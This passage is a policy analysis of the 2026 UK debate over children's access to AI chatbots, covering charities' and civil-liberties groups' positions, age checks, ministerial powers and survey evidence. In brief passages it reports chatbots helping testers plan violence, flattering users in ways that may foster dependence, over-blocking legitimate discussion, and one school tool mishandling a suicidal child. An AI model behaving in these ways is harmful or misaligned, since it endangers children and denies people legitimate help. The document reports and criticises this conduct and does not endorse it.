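There is still a good case for starting with illegal content, because Parliament has already defined it and hardly anyone defends it. A rule against emotional dependence would require somebody to decide when a friendly reply becomes manipulative. 5Rights proposed giving such decisions to its expert panel, which would set standards before a product reached teenagers. Although the panel could examine a whole product where a regulator might look at single messages, it would still have to decide what counts as manipulative.

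De Souza and 5Rights also wanted a much wider scope than techUK, which would have limited new duties to companion services. De Souza wanted rules for "any and every" chatbot. 5Rights agreed that the case for restrictions was strongest where a chatbot simulates a relationship, but said a company should not escape its duties by calling its product educational.

It supported this with an audit of MagicSchool AI, a platform that schools use. When a child expressed suicidal thoughts, the software at first gave only American emergency contacts, then gave British numbers after several more prompts. The researchers also found that MagicSchool exposed children to commercial tracking by default, including by advertisers associated with adult services. The audit covers one product and does not show that AI tutors make children dependent, but it does show that a tool can be unsafe in a crisis even if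 it has nothing to do with companionship.

5Rights also saw a contradiction in the government's policy. Ministers were asking whether chatbots were too dangerous for children while promoting AI tutoring tools that they said could benefit 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. Pupils may have little choice about software that a teacher uses in class, unlike a companion app, which they can delete.

### How typical these organisations were

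DSIT's published summary of emails suggests that many groups shared the four organisations' concerns. Civil society respondents described children becoming emotionally reliant on chatbots because of flattery, persistent memory and features that prolong use, much the same process that concerned 5Rights and the Molly Rose Foundation.

Their proposed remedies varied more. Some respondents wanted to ban under-13s only from higher-risk services such as companions, which is milder than 5Rights' proposal. None of the age limits DSIT reported from the emails was as strict as De Souza's. Some civil society groups also valued the emotional support she wanted to rule out, and said chatbots could help vulnerable children feel less lonely. Children's charities also disagreed about the minimum age for social media. Coram's *Summary Report* supports a minimum of at least 16, while 5Rights and the Molly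 Rose Foundation preferred 13.

The summary may understate how many groups wanted testing. DSIT attributed the call for independent safety testing before release to a single respondent, although 5Rights, De Souza and the IWF all asked for some form of testing or proof. Officials may have counted these proposals under "safety by design", or the organisations may have answered through the questionnaire. The questionnaire drew 236 responses from civil society and community organisations, but DSIT's published totals combine these with responses from more than 23,000 individuals.

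Those totals show a difference between the charities and the people who chose to respond. When asked which chatbot features were most risky, 82% selected the imitation of romantic relationships. Features that encourage more questions (59%) and memory (54%) ranked lowest of the twelve, though both are central to the charities' explanation of dependence. A romantic chatbot looks dangerous at once, whereas memory may seem merely convenient until someone explains what it can do when combined with flattery.

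It is harder to know how far children agree with the organisations that speak for them, though several tried to find out. Molly Rose Foundation's *Our Consultation Response* describes an open event at which young people joined campaigners, teachers and politicians. LifeLab, a health education programme at the University of Southampton, wrote its submission with researchers aged 13 to 19. The IWF reported a discussion in which young people said chatbots made it easier to ask questions they would not take to a parent or teacher, and could feel safer than searching the open internet.

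These events let children share their views but did not measure their support for any proposal. De Souza commissioned a poll of 2,000 children in April that asked what would make them feel safer online. 35% chose having an adult to talk to if they saw something bad, and only 10% chose having no access to social media. She did not report an equivalent result for chatbots.

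## What civil-liberties and privacy organisations objected to

De Souza had wanted app stores, device makers and internet providers to check ages, as well as chatbot companies. Civil-liberties and privacy organisations feared a very similar system. They concentrated on age checks and the powers ministers were taking, and paid little attention to the illegal content duties in the February plan.

Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch made most of the objections. Both wrote mainly about social media and VPNs. Many of their arguments, but not all, also apply to chatbots.

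### What they said about chatbots

Open Rights Group made its most direct comments on chatbots two months before the February plan. In *Online Safety Act Parliamentary Petition Debate Briefing*, Baker and Killock (2025) advised MPs who were about to debate a petition, with over 550,000 signatures, to repeal the Act. They thought the evidence on chatbots was mixed, found some of it "very concerning", and criticised chatbots' flattering tone, which also worried the children's charities. They did not oppose regulation, but if Parliament extended the Act to chatbots, they wanted it to address the Act's effects on privacy and free expression at the same time.

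Civil-liberties and privacy organisations feared that teenagers might have to show ID or scan their faces, and could lose any benefits they get from chatbots. They also expected companies to block too much. They said AI tools already tend to treat discussion of sex or racism as harmful because the tools handle context badly, and that a duty to keep harmful content from children could make the filters stricter. They also said legal costs could discourage small developers and so help the largest ones.

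Ministers could address the concern about small developers by exempting whole kinds of AI service or by applying the rules only above a threshold, according to the UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. But a generous exemption would alarm Samaritans, which had complained about the lack of action against small, risky services. Baker and Killock suggested exempting small, low-risk community forums while letting Ofcom impose the full duties on any it considered dangerous. The same approach could work for chatbots.

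In its February statement, Open Rights Group listed the illegal content duties for chatbots and raised no specific objection to them. James Baker, who ran its work on big technology companies, complained that the government was "abandoning comprehensive AI regulation under pressure from Big Tech". The group did object to age limits on chatbots, because millions more people would have to hand over biometric data, such as face scans.

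By May, chatbots had almost disappeared from these organisations' objections. Open Rights Group's *Growing Up in an Online World*, its response to the consultation, has no section on chatbots, although the government had asked five questions about them. That month, nineteen organisations, including Big Brother Watch, Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, signed a joint statement against age gates. The statement, Open Rights Group's *UK policymakers must prioritise addressing the roots of online harm*, mentions video games, VPNs and "even static websites", but not chatbots.

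### Whether adults would have to prove their age

A company cannot identify the children among its users without checking the adults too. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, said a social media ban would therefore mean "mandatory online ID checks for us all". In the group's *All social media users required to verify their age* (2026), she listed the government's options as identity documents, "biometric age guesstimates" and AI analysis of people's behaviour. She thought the last two were so inaccurate that many millions of people would still end up showing ID.

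Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on a Proposed Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026) explains that a face scan cannot distinguish someone the day before their 16th birthday from the same person the day after. Anyone the software wrongly judges to be too young needs to prove their age another way, which in practice often means showing a passport.

This is convincing for teenagers and adults who look young, but much less so for a 50-year-old, whom the software is unlikely to mistake for a child. Big Brother Watch gave no calculation for its "many millions".

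Open Rights Group reported that 371 security and privacy academics in 29 countries had argued in an open letter that the age-check technologies now coming into use are ineffective and carry significant risks. The number of signatories soon passed 400. They wanted governments to stop introducing age checks "until the scientific consensus settles" on the benefits, harms and feasibility, as quoted in Open Rights Group's *MPs give ministers powers to restrict entire Internet*.

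The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for age-check companies, replied to the letter point by point. According to AVPA (2026), the academics argued that people would have to prove their age online for routine activities that require no such proof offline, and that this would make them easier to track. They also argued that elderly people and undocumented migrants could lose access because they lacked a suitable phone or document, and that a reliable system would need government digital IDs that worked worldwide, which do not exist.

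The association accused the academics of judging every age check by the worst ones. It said a good check can prove that someone is over 18 without revealing their name. In a "double-blind" design, the age-check company does not learn which site the person is visiting, and the site does not learn who the person is. The association also thought companies could avoid excluding people by offering several ways to prove age.

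Much of this disagreement is about timing. The academics were concerned with the systems companies were introducing, while the association described systems companies could build. It called the remaining problem "engineering complexity, not conceptual impossibility", but that does not address the concerns of people who have to prove their age before the engineering is finished.

### One question to a chatbot under three rules

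Big Brother Watch's briefing on social media gave the example of a 26-year-old victim of domestic abuse who needs anonymous support. If she instead asked a chatbot, without logging in, whether her partner's control of her bank account counts as abuse, the information she would have to hand over would depend on the rule.

| Rule | Before she can ask | If the system makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All chatbots are for over-18s only | A face scan, an identity document, or details such as a credit card, bank account, phone number or email address | She must try another method, perhaps an identity document |
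| Only sexual features are for over-18s | Nothing | She faces the same checks if the chatbot takes her question for a sexual request |
| The company estimates age from behaviour | No document or scan, but the company analyses how she uses the chatbot | She gets a restricted version, or must prove her age |

The methods in the first row come from Ofcom's guidance, as listed by Reason (2026), an American libertarian magazine. Several would be difficult for this woman. Her partner may control her cards and bank account, and Big Brother Watch pointed out that abusers sometimes confiscate identity documents. A face scan might be her best option, but if the company sets a safety margin above 18, a 26-year-old could fall inside it. A double-blind system would make it hard for anyone to connect her name with her question, but she has no way of telling whether she is using one or a badly designed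 system that would allow it.

A limit on sexual features would be far better for her. It would still depend on the chatbot's judgement, which Baker and Killock distrusted. A question about sexual coercion might set off the filter when a question about money would not. The 19 organisations warned that age limits on particular features could still force all users through checks "to retain full access". That applies to an adult who wants every feature, but not to her, because she only wants an answer to her question.

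Big Brother Watch called estimating age from behaviour, such as clicks and scrolling speed, a step towards "widespread granular personal surveillance". It said the method also discriminates against adults whose behaviour looks childish, including some with learning disabilities. The method seems the least intrusive because, as the trade association said, it generally uses data that people provide anyway. But a chatbot company could analyse what the woman writes about her relationship, which is more intimate than clicks or scrolling speed. If she asks one question without an account, the company has very little to analyse. OpenAI deals with this by giving people who are not logged in the more protective version of ChatGPT.

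Reason's list of methods also leaves out behavioural estimation, except for estimates based on an email address. The government might therefore have to accept a weaker standard of proof if it wanted to avoid checking most adults directly.

### Who regulates the companies that check ages

Open Rights Group wrote to Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, about the companies that carry out age checks. In *Sign the open letter to DSIT on regulating age assurance*, the group complains that there is no public register of approved companies, that the companies need not meet any specific privacy or security standard beyond data protection law, and that platforms do not have to choose a certified company. It contrasts this with card payments, where banks can close badly managed systems.

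More than 600 members of the public signed the letter, as did the Age Verification Providers Association. The association had good reason to sign because its defence of age checks depends on companies building them well, which compulsory standards would require. The standards might also protect careful companies from cheaper competitors. Open Rights Group said in May that the department had not replied to its correspondence about the proposal.

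The best evidence for the group's concern is a 2025 breach in which hackers targeted a company that the chat platform Discord used for age verification. The breach may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. Open Rights Group also pointed out that Peter Thiel, co-founder of the surveillance and data company Palantir, has invested heavily in Persona, an age-check company that Discord, Reddit and Roblox have used. This is weaker evidence, because Thiel's connection to Palantir does not show that Persona misused anyone's data.

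Data protection law applies to the age-check industry, so calling it "unregulated" goes too far. Open Rights Group itself reported that the Spanish data protection authority had fined Yoti, a leading age-check company, €950,000. However, the best-known cases brought by the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concerned platforms that did too little to check users' ages. In a statement of 15 June, the ICO (2026) cited its action against Reddit and Imgur for failing to use robust age checks and for processing the data of under-13s without a lawful basis. Cases like these push platforms to use age-check companies. Open Rights Group wanted those companies to meet a compulsory standard, much as the children's charities wanted chatbots to pass tests before children used them.

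### The powers that ministers took

In February, Open Rights Group said that Henry VIII powers would "virtually remove parliamentary scrutiny". It cited research by the Hansard Society, an independent body that studies Parliament, which found that the House of Commons had not rejected a statutory instrument (the usual form of secondary legislation) since 1979.

The Department for Education, which was responsible for the bill containing section 214A, replied that both Houses would have to approve any regulations. It said it had left the details to ministers because the consultation was unfinished and technology was changing quickly. Approval by the Commons is a weak check when the government has a majority. A majority also helps the government pass ordinary bills, but MPs and peers can amend those, which they generally cannot do with regulations.

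England and Fox (2026), in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* for the Hansard Society, made the constitutional argument in more detail, focusing on the chatbot power as the government had proposed it in March. The government called the power "appropriately constrained and predictable" because ministers would impose duties similar to those already in the Act. England and Fox replied that the text said the power "includes" such duties, which did not limit it to them. Ministers could also create criminal offences, impose fees or give themselves further powers that might receive less scrutiny. Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, had noticed that new offences could apply to people who use AI tools as well as to companies.

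The pace bothered Hall too. In *Another Software Update to Online Safety* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026), he recalled publishing a note on the chatbot power only minutes before learning of the proposed power over children's access. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, said the changes amounted to "a third of the Online Safety Act", according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*.

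England and Fox thought the government exaggerated the time it would save, because Parliament can pass a short bill within weeks or even days. But ministers would first have to find room for that bill among their others, and they wanted to avoid that wait.

Open Rights Group worried more about a future government, such as a Reform UK one that might force people to prove their age before they could see LGBT content. It said ministers would not have to demonstrate harm to children. It is right that section 214A does not require proof of harm, but ministers can use the section only to protect children from a risk of harm. Courts can also strike down regulations that exceed the minister's powers or breach human rights, which they cannot do to an Act of Parliament. England and Fox counted this as a disadvantage because lawsuits cause delay, but it should somewhat reassure a civil-liberties group.

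The bill also proposed letting ministers regulate how companies verify the age of people who consent to the use of their data. In *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, delli Santi (2026) warned for Open Rights Group that ministers could use this power to make a government digital identity compulsory for these age checks, or to rewrite basic parts of data protection law. If the changes were bad enough, the European Union might stop allowing personal data to flow freely to Britain, which would cost businesses an estimated £1.6 billion in compliance. The Department for Education replied that ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner first. Delli Santi wanted the Lords to reject the power, or at least to accept an amendment from the human rights group Liberty requiring the regulations to be proportionate.

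In February, Open Rights Group also complained that ministers had not consulted civil-liberties groups. On 2 March the government invited civil society to respond to the consultation, as Parallel Parliament's *"Growing up in the Online World" Consultation* (2026) records. But the powers became law on 29 April, four weeks before the consultation closed. After that, the groups could still try to influence how ministers used the powers, but it was too late to argue against granting them.

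### Lawful speech and children's own rights

Open Rights Group argued in its consultation response that requiring an age check for material anyone may lawfully see offline restricts free expression, because a third party must approve each reader. It said this makes some people anxious and leads them to censor themselves, and that supporters had written to describe the effect on their mental health. Their letters show that some people are harmed but not how common this is, since supporters of a privacy group probably mind age checks more than most people do.

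Anonymity may matter more with a chatbot than on social media. People on Samaritans' panel said chatbots felt private and less judgmental. Some might not have asked their questions if they had needed to show a passport first.

Article 13 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children's freedom to seek, receive and share information. Open Rights Group gave the example of young people with cystic fibrosis, whose doctors often advise them not to meet others with the condition because of the risk of infection. They rely on the internet to find friends who understand their illness. A chatbot cannot replace those friends, so this example supports access to social media much more than access to chatbots. The 19 organisations gave an example that fits chatbots better, which is that a young person may need information about family abuse or sexuality that feels unsafe to look for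 offline.

The Foundation for Information Policy Research, which also responded to the consultation, said the government could not impose a solution "over the heads" of the children affected and the people who care for them.

Yet the same UN convention requires governments to protect children from abuse and exploitation, and 5Rights wanted to keep under-13s off chatbots. The age-check association argued that a lack of perfect proof does not justify doing nothing about credible harm. Neither right overrides the other, so a lot depends on what the rule takes away. Teenagers lose very little information if only romantic role-play is blocked, but may lose a good deal if they are barred from the whole chatbot.

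### VPNs

Big Brother Watch's first response to the February plan was about VPNs. In *Response to government plans to limit children’s access to VPNs* (2026), its legal and policy officer Maya Thomas said that VPN companies could enforce an age limit only by checking every user. She said that having to provide ID or a face scan "utterly defeats the point" of a privacy tool. The VPN users she mentioned included journalists, whistleblowers and victims of domestic abuse, as well as the many workplaces that use VPNs for remote access.

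This objection is stronger than the one about social media, because the purpose of a VPN is privacy. Open Rights Group added that VPNs can protect young people from stalking and grooming. It suggested stopping free VPN companies from exploiting their users' browsing data, since children can get a free VPN more easily than a paid one.

Some opponents had a commercial interest. Four VPN sellers (ExpressVPN, IPVanish, Mullvad and Proton) and the VPN Trust Initiative signed the joint statement, which TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, Mullvad, ExpressVPN, and Mozilla among the 19 organizations* (2026) dates to 5 May. Their commercial interest does not make them wrong, and campaign groups with nothing to sell signed the same text.

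The government argued that some children might use VPNs to avoid protections meant for them. But the Department for Education admitted that evidence about children's use was "still emerging", and promised more research before ministers used the power. The age-check association did not support the idea either, saying there was no need to ban VPNs because companies could detect signs that a user's apparent location was wrong. That would leave VPNs alone but require companies to look more closely at the people who use them. The government later decided against an age limit.

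### Business models and market power

James Baker said in February that the government was "playing whack-a-mole" by targeting individual harms and features instead of the power of the largest technology companies. Open Rights Group used the same phrase in its consultation response and warned that companies might respond to limits on particular features by introducing new features that the rules did not cover.

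The response also uses a thought experiment from the technology writer Mike Masnick. If every video on Instagram showed paint drying, hardly anyone would become addicted to it, even with infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The group concluded that such features do most harm when combined with compelling content and a business that profits from attention. It wanted limits on advertising that relies on detailed profiles of users, and interoperability, which would let people move to another social network without losing touch with their friends.

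This works less well for chatbots. A social network's features can be separated from its videos, but a chatbot writes its own content, so its flattery is both a feature and part of the content. Interoperability would not help much either, because people who leave a chatbot have no friends on it to lose. They are more likely to stay because of its memory of earlier conversations or their attachment to it. If they could take that memory to a competitor, they could switch more easily, but they might become dependent on the new chatbot instead.

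The argument about incentives applies much better, and the Molly Rose Foundation had made it too. The foundation still wanted restrictions on risky features, because changing how an industry makes money takes years and children are using chatbots now. Open Rights Group said that design rules would not be enough on their own, but it did not dismiss safer design.

### Private conversations with a chatbot

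Very few organisations discussed how illegal content duties might affect private conversations with chatbots. Rei-Anderson, the Edinburgh lecturer, warned in February that the duties could push companies to monitor these conversations. Open Rights Group did not raise the issue in its February statement or its consultation response, and the joint statement does not mention it.

The omission is surprising, because Open Rights Group has long opposed the monitoring of private messages between people. Its *Who's checking on your chats in private online spaces?* made that case while Parliament was debating the Online Safety Bill. In December 2025, Baker and Killock asked Parliament to abolish Ofcom's "technology notices", which can require a service to look for child abuse or terrorism material even in encrypted messages. According to the government's memorandum, regulations under section 216A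 could give Ofcom similar powers over AI-generated content from chatbots.

A chatbot company normally has to process users' words in readable form to answer them, so the usual objection that scanning would break encryption mostly does not apply. That objection applies to encrypted messages between two people, which the company carrying them cannot read.

If the rules cover only what the chatbot produces, the company can check each answer before sending it and need not keep a record of the user. But section 216A also covers people who use AI to commit serious offences, and to detect them a company would have to examine what users type. According to the memorandum, regulations may also require companies to report child sexual abuse material. A poorly designed system could flag an adult describing abuse they suffered as a child, and staff might then read the conversation. Ministers could limit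 that risk by restricting what companies may store and whom they must report, but section 216A leaves those details to the regulations.

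## The surveys and chatbot tests cited in the debate

During 2026 the government, Ofcom and Internet Matters surveyed thousands of families, and campaigners tested chatbots. This research is good evidence of how many children use chatbots and what parents want from the law, but much weaker evidence of how chatbots affect children.

### Who answered the consultation

The total of 116,211 responses adds together some very different groups. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published this breakdown on 4 June:

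| Route | Responses | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | 24,534 | Volunteers |
| Short survey for parents | 39,116 | Volunteers |
| Short survey for children and young people | 5,113 | Volunteers |
| Panel survey of parents | 5,011 | A representative sample |
| Panel survey of young people | 9,017 | A representative sample |
| Campaign emails | 33,141 | People sending identical or nearly identical text |
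| Other emails | 279 | Many organisations, some individuals |

Only the two panels, about 12% of the total, can support a claim about parents or young people in general. The campaign emails mainly show how many supporters the organisers could reach. Some people may have responded by more than one route, and DSIT did not remove any duplicates.

The research company that ran the panels set quotas for characteristics such as region, ethnicity and social class, then weighted the results to match the UK population. It also asked volunteers the same questions through a government website, so differences between the two sets of answers come mainly from who took part. These differences were sometimes very large. In Savanta's *Children's Wellbeing Online*, 42% of panel parents with children aged 10 to 15 agreed that the benefits of social media outweighed the risks for their own child, compared with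 11% among the volunteers.

Parents who volunteered wanted more restrictions than the panel did, while young volunteers wanted fewer. This would be expected if worried parents and teenagers who feared losing their apps had the strongest reasons to respond. DSIT also acknowledged that families from lower socio-economic backgrounds were underrepresented among the volunteers.

The results could depend as much on how a question was worded as on who answered it. In the panel, 76% of parents agreed that the minimum age for social media should be at least 16. But when Savanta asked parents to rank a blanket ban against narrower measures, only 16% of the panel put the ban first, compared with 63% of the volunteers.

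On 28 May, two days after the consultation closed, the technology secretary quoted figures on parents' support for a social media age limit in a media interview, without waiting for the panel results. DSIT's *Parental support for a social media minimum age of 16* (2026) explained a few days later that these figures came only from parents who had completed the full questionnaire. They reflected the views of highly motivated parents, although the panel also showed a clear majority in favour on this question.

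### How an AI tool sorted the written answers

DSIT used Consult, an AI tool the government built for public consultations, to analyse the written answers to the full questionnaire. Consult first suggested common themes. Officials checked these against real responses, corrected inaccurate themes and discarded irrelevant or repetitive ones. Consult then counted how many responses mentioned each remaining theme.

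Officials departed from the usual process by running Consult on the first 12,000 or so responses, about halfway through the consultation, and using the resulting themes to guide the final analysis. Consult could therefore have missed an argument that became common only in May. To reduce this risk, officials flagged later responses, reviewed detailed ones that fitted no theme, and checked that the early responses resembled the full set. They read the 279 emails themselves.

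The published results are still imprecise because DSIT replaced the counts with words such as "some", which means 26% to 45% of responses. According to the summary, some respondents thought chatbots could support personalised learning and some saw little or no benefit in them, so a reader can't tell which opinion was more common.

Counting themes also measures only what people thought to mention. "Very few" respondents, at most 5%, named emotional support as a benefit of chatbots, but others may also have thought chatbots could provide it.

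### What people said about restricting chatbots

Large majorities in every group that Savanta surveyed wanted some restrictions on chatbots:

| Should AI chatbots have... | Parents, panel | Parents, volunteers | Ages 16 to 21, panel | Ages 16 to 21, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum age requirements? | 84% | 94% | 83% | 66% |
| restricted access to certain features? | 85% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

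The panel results are the best evidence that the public would accept new rules. They do not settle the disagreement among children's organisations over the age limit, because the question did not specify an age. A parent who agrees with 5Rights on a limit of 13 and one who prefers the Children's Commissioner's limit of 18 would give the same answer.

The full questionnaire asked people which restrictions they wanted. Of the 20,932 who answered, 35% wanted only a minimum age, 11% wanted only limits on features, 30% wanted both and 19% wanted neither. Most of those who wanted neither were not parents. DSIT's totals imply that 27% of non-parents wanted neither, compared with 8% of parents.

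These figures exclude children under 16 because Savanta asked only 16- to 21-year-olds about chatbots. Many of those respondents are adults, whom an age limit for children would not restrict. Younger children took part in youth events for the same research programme, and DSIT's *Children's wellbeing online* reports that chatbots "came up a lot" there as a concern. The events could bring out children's worries but could not measure how many children would support an age limit.

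When Savanta asked panel parents to pick the three riskiest features, 46% included romantic relationships, 36% included chatbots that seem to have real thoughts or feelings, and 34% included simulated friendship. Only 16% included wrong answers that sound confident. In the full questionnaire, where people could tick as many features as they liked, 82% ticked false answers, the same share as ticked romance. The parents' top-three choices support the charities' emphasis on simulated relationships better than the full questionnaire results do.

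Only 6% of the panel of parents put having someone to talk to among the three main benefits of chatbots for children, while 22% of the 16- to 21-year-olds named it as a benefit.

### Age checks for adults

Civil-liberties groups had warned that restrictions on children would mean identity checks for everyone. The consultation asked whether adults should complete age checks more often "if it means children are safer online". In the full questionnaire, 84% of parents agreed. Among the other respondents, 46% agreed and 48% disagreed, according to a calculation from DSIT's totals.

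Savanta's panel of parents gave much the same result as the parents who volunteered, with 81% in favour and 8% against. But the statement they were given assumes that age checks make children safer, which opponents dispute. A parent could agree with the statement and still doubt this. The statement also does not mention passports or face scans, so the result shows support for the aim more than acceptance of a particular method.

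A bigger gap in the evidence is that neither panel included adults over 21 without children, although age checks would apply to them too. They could answer the full questionnaire, but only as volunteers. The surveys therefore cannot support a claim by the government that adults in general accept more checks, or by Big Brother Watch that they do not.

Among 16- to 21-year-olds, 66% of the panel thought age checks would help keep them safer online, compared with 27% of the volunteers. Only 19% of the panel thought they would not, compared with 62% of the volunteers. The volunteers were also twice as likely to expect that children would have to share private information such as ID (78% against 38%). Privacy campaigners could fairly cite the volunteers' answers as evidence of strong feeling among some young people, but not as the majority view.

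### What children use chatbots for

Groups on different sides of the debate could agree on Internet Matters' figures. techUK and two of the children's organisations all cited the charity's research, which includes *Me, myself & AI* (2025). In the charity's later survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, conducted in April and May 2026, 71% had ever used a chatbot, up from 64% a year earlier (Lai, 2026, *One year of the Protection of Children Codes*). Both surveys were nationally representative, so they support the claim that chatbot use is common and growing.

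The surveys give less support to the idea that children mainly use chatbots for friendship. In its consultation submission, Internet Matters (2026) listed schoolwork (42%), finding information (40%), curiosity (40%) and fun or escapism (24%) among children's most common reasons for using them. It used the same research to argue for rules aimed at the riskiest services and features, and against blanket bans for under-16s. That is reasonable, since an outright ban would affect far more homework than companionship, but the figures do not show that the smaller number of children who use chatbots for company are safe.

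For research dated 24 November, the regulator Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online safety education group Children of the Digital Age. Among those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Roughly 7% of children online had therefore used a chatbot for companionship.

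Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so every day. However, it gives the age range for the 81% figure as 11 to 17, which would leave out the youngest children.

The research came out too late for use in the consultation or the parliamentary debates. Ofcom's remark that children were turning to chatbots for companionship is accurate, but it applies to about one in eleven young users.

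Even that figure depends on what a child means by company. Children of the Digital Age pointed out that a child who asks for advice about a quarrel may not think of it as company. Another may enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached. Carrigan (2026), in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, had already criticised Ofcom's adult survey for equating conversation with companionship.

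Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), whose title is easily confused with that of the Internet Matters report, found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. Different definitions probably explain much of the contrast between the two surveys, and Autonomy's respondents were also older. Its figure could include people who tried a companion once out of curiosity. Only about half of those who had used one were regular users, so the figure would greatly overstate the share of young people who rely on chatbots for friendship.

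In May, Ofcom had reported that more than half of children aged 8 to 17 used AI tools, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom report highlights growing AI use among UK children online*. That survey and the one in November may have defined use differently, so the November figure of 81% does not prove that use rose sharply in six months. The increase from 64% to 71% reported by Internet Matters is a safer estimate of growth.

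### How children get round age checks

The most quoted evidence on evading age checks comes from Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act: Are children safer online?* (2026). The charity surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September 2025, about two months after the Act's protections for children took effect. Of the children, 46% thought age checks were easy to bypass, 17% thought they were difficult, and 32% said they had bypassed one.

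Parents completed their part of the survey before handing it to the child, so some children may have been reluctant to admit what they had done.

The 32% covers several different methods, of which the most common were entering a false birthdate (13%), using someone else's login (9%) and using someone else's device (8%). The Age Verification Providers Association, an industry body, argued in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that entering a false birthdate does not defeat an age check, because asking for a birthdate was never a real check. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but asking for a birthdate does not count as an age check under the Act either. The survey is therefore better evidence that many sites still had weak checks than that strong checks fail.

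One mother's story attracted more attention than the percentages. She said that her 12-year-old son had drawn on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil and that the software had accepted him as 15 (Euronews, 2026). Internet Matters mentioned drawn-on facial hair in its summary directly after the survey results, which could make it look like a common method. The charity later confirmed to the industry body that such accounts came only from its focus groups, which included 23 children and 21 parents. The case shows that at least one system was poor, but it does not show how often children get past such checks.

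Only 7% of the children surveyed said they had used a VPN to get round an age check, so VPNs mattered less than one would expect from the political argument. This supports the civil-liberties groups' case that an age limit on VPNs would inconvenience many adults to stop a few children.

For chatbots, borrowed logins and devices may be the harder problem. A child who uses a parent's account looks like an adult to the company unless its software detects signs of a child in the conversation. Parents may not object, either. In the same survey, 26% had allowed their child to bypass an age check, and 17% had actively helped. The parents who told the government they wanted more age checks were a different sample, but some parents must want strict rules in general and exceptions for their own children.

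Children who did not discuss their online activity with their parents were more likely to have bypassed a check (37% against 26%). De Souza and others had warned that children might hide harm they experienced on a service they were not supposed to use. The figures fit that warning, but secretive children may simply be more inclined to break rules.

According to Lai, 33% of children aged 9 to 12 use TikTok, even though its minimum age is 13. A limit of 13 for chatbots, which 5Rights proposed, could fail in the same way if companies enforced it no better. In July, Ofcom wrote in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) that age checks were spreading at "an unprecedented scale" but that "the job is not done". Checks and evasion can both be widespread, since a site may check new users while leaving younger children on existing accounts.

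The Molly Rose Foundation and techUK cited early Australian data on under-16s who still had social media after the ban there. The data support their claim that a legal age limit does not by itself remove children from a service. They do not prove that the ban has failed, which would require a comparison with how many children used these services before it, and how much. The data also do not show how many children would keep using a chatbot under an age limit.

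### What chatbots do when somebody tests them

Testers can send a chatbot a request that hardly any child makes and see how it responds, which a survey cannot show.

The most politically influential test came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose work Baroness Kidron cited in support of her proposed offences. Eight of the ten chatbots tested helped with planning violence, which is good evidence for her claim that companies were releasing products with inadequate safeguards. The other two did not, which suggests that refusing such requests was technically possible.

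Testers set out to find failures, so the result does not show how often ordinary users receive such help, or whether anybody has acted on it. It also does not show that a criminal offence would work better than regulation. The score applies only to the versions on the market at the time. The leading companies have since released newer models, and only repeating the test could show whether those are safer.

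An organisation that DSIT did not name told the consultation that half of the 59 companion chatbot platforms it had examined displayed sexualised content on their landing pages without an age gate. This supports the case for age checks on such sites, because a child who came across one by accident could see the material without starting a conversation. The figure does not measure how many children visit these sites or what the chatbots go on to say.

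The surveys and tests thus point to different priorities. Panel parents worried most about romance, most children who use chatbots use them for ordinary tasks such as homework, and the best-known test was about violence. These priorities can all be valid, because a rare use can be very dangerous and a chatbot that helps a child with fractions may still fail badly when that child is in crisis. The 5Rights audit of a school platform found such a failure.

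Most of these tests came from groups that were already campaigning for tighter rules. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, said the regulator was doing its own research on chatbot services as part of its duties under the Act. Ofcom has less reason than a campaign group or a company to want a particular result, and it can use what it learns to decide which services to investigate.

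### Whether chatbots cause dependence

Nearly every children's organisation warned that chatbots could make children dependent. Lai wrote that existing regulation does not deal with "over-reliance, emotional dependency and addiction", but gave no figures showing how many children suffer from them or whether chatbots were the cause. The surveys don't show this either, because a child who uses a chatbot every day may depend on it or may just be using it for homework.

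In the consultation, 72% of those who answered the question about risky features selected flattering language. This figure measures public concern but is not evidence of whether flattery harms children, because most respondents had no special knowledge of the matter.

Stronger evidence would come from following the same children for a year or more, measuring their loneliness, sleep and friendships before heavy chatbot use began and checking whether these later got worse. Researchers could also randomly assign teenagers to use either a normal chatbot or a version without memory or flattery, then compare the two groups.

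The government's research note, *Beyond the headlines*, says that "robust evidence and continued evaluation are essential" to protect children while letting them enjoy their online lives. Such research takes years, though, and better surveys would not settle De Souza's argument for acting first, which is about who should bear the risk in the meantime.

The industry's claims have a similar weakness. Companies told DSIT that chatbots help children to learn, and many children do use them for schoolwork. But that can include having a chatbot write an essay for them, so using one for schoolwork doesn't by itself show that a child is learning. To show a benefit, someone would have to test what pupils can do afterwards without the chatbot.

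## How the groups answered the government's decisions of June and July 2026

The government announced its main decisions on children and chatbots on 15 June 2026, less than three weeks after the consultation closed, without waiting for long-term studies of dependence or learning. It announced more on 15 July. It was much firmer about sexual content than about emotional dependence, and it did not impose a general age limit on chatbots.

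### The June decisions

In its progress statement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out two rules. Companies whose chatbots exist mainly to provide sexual relationships would have to keep out everyone under 18. General-purpose chatbots could still serve children, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction. The department noted that children use general-purpose chatbots more than any other kind, and said using them safely and critically would be an increasingly important skill.

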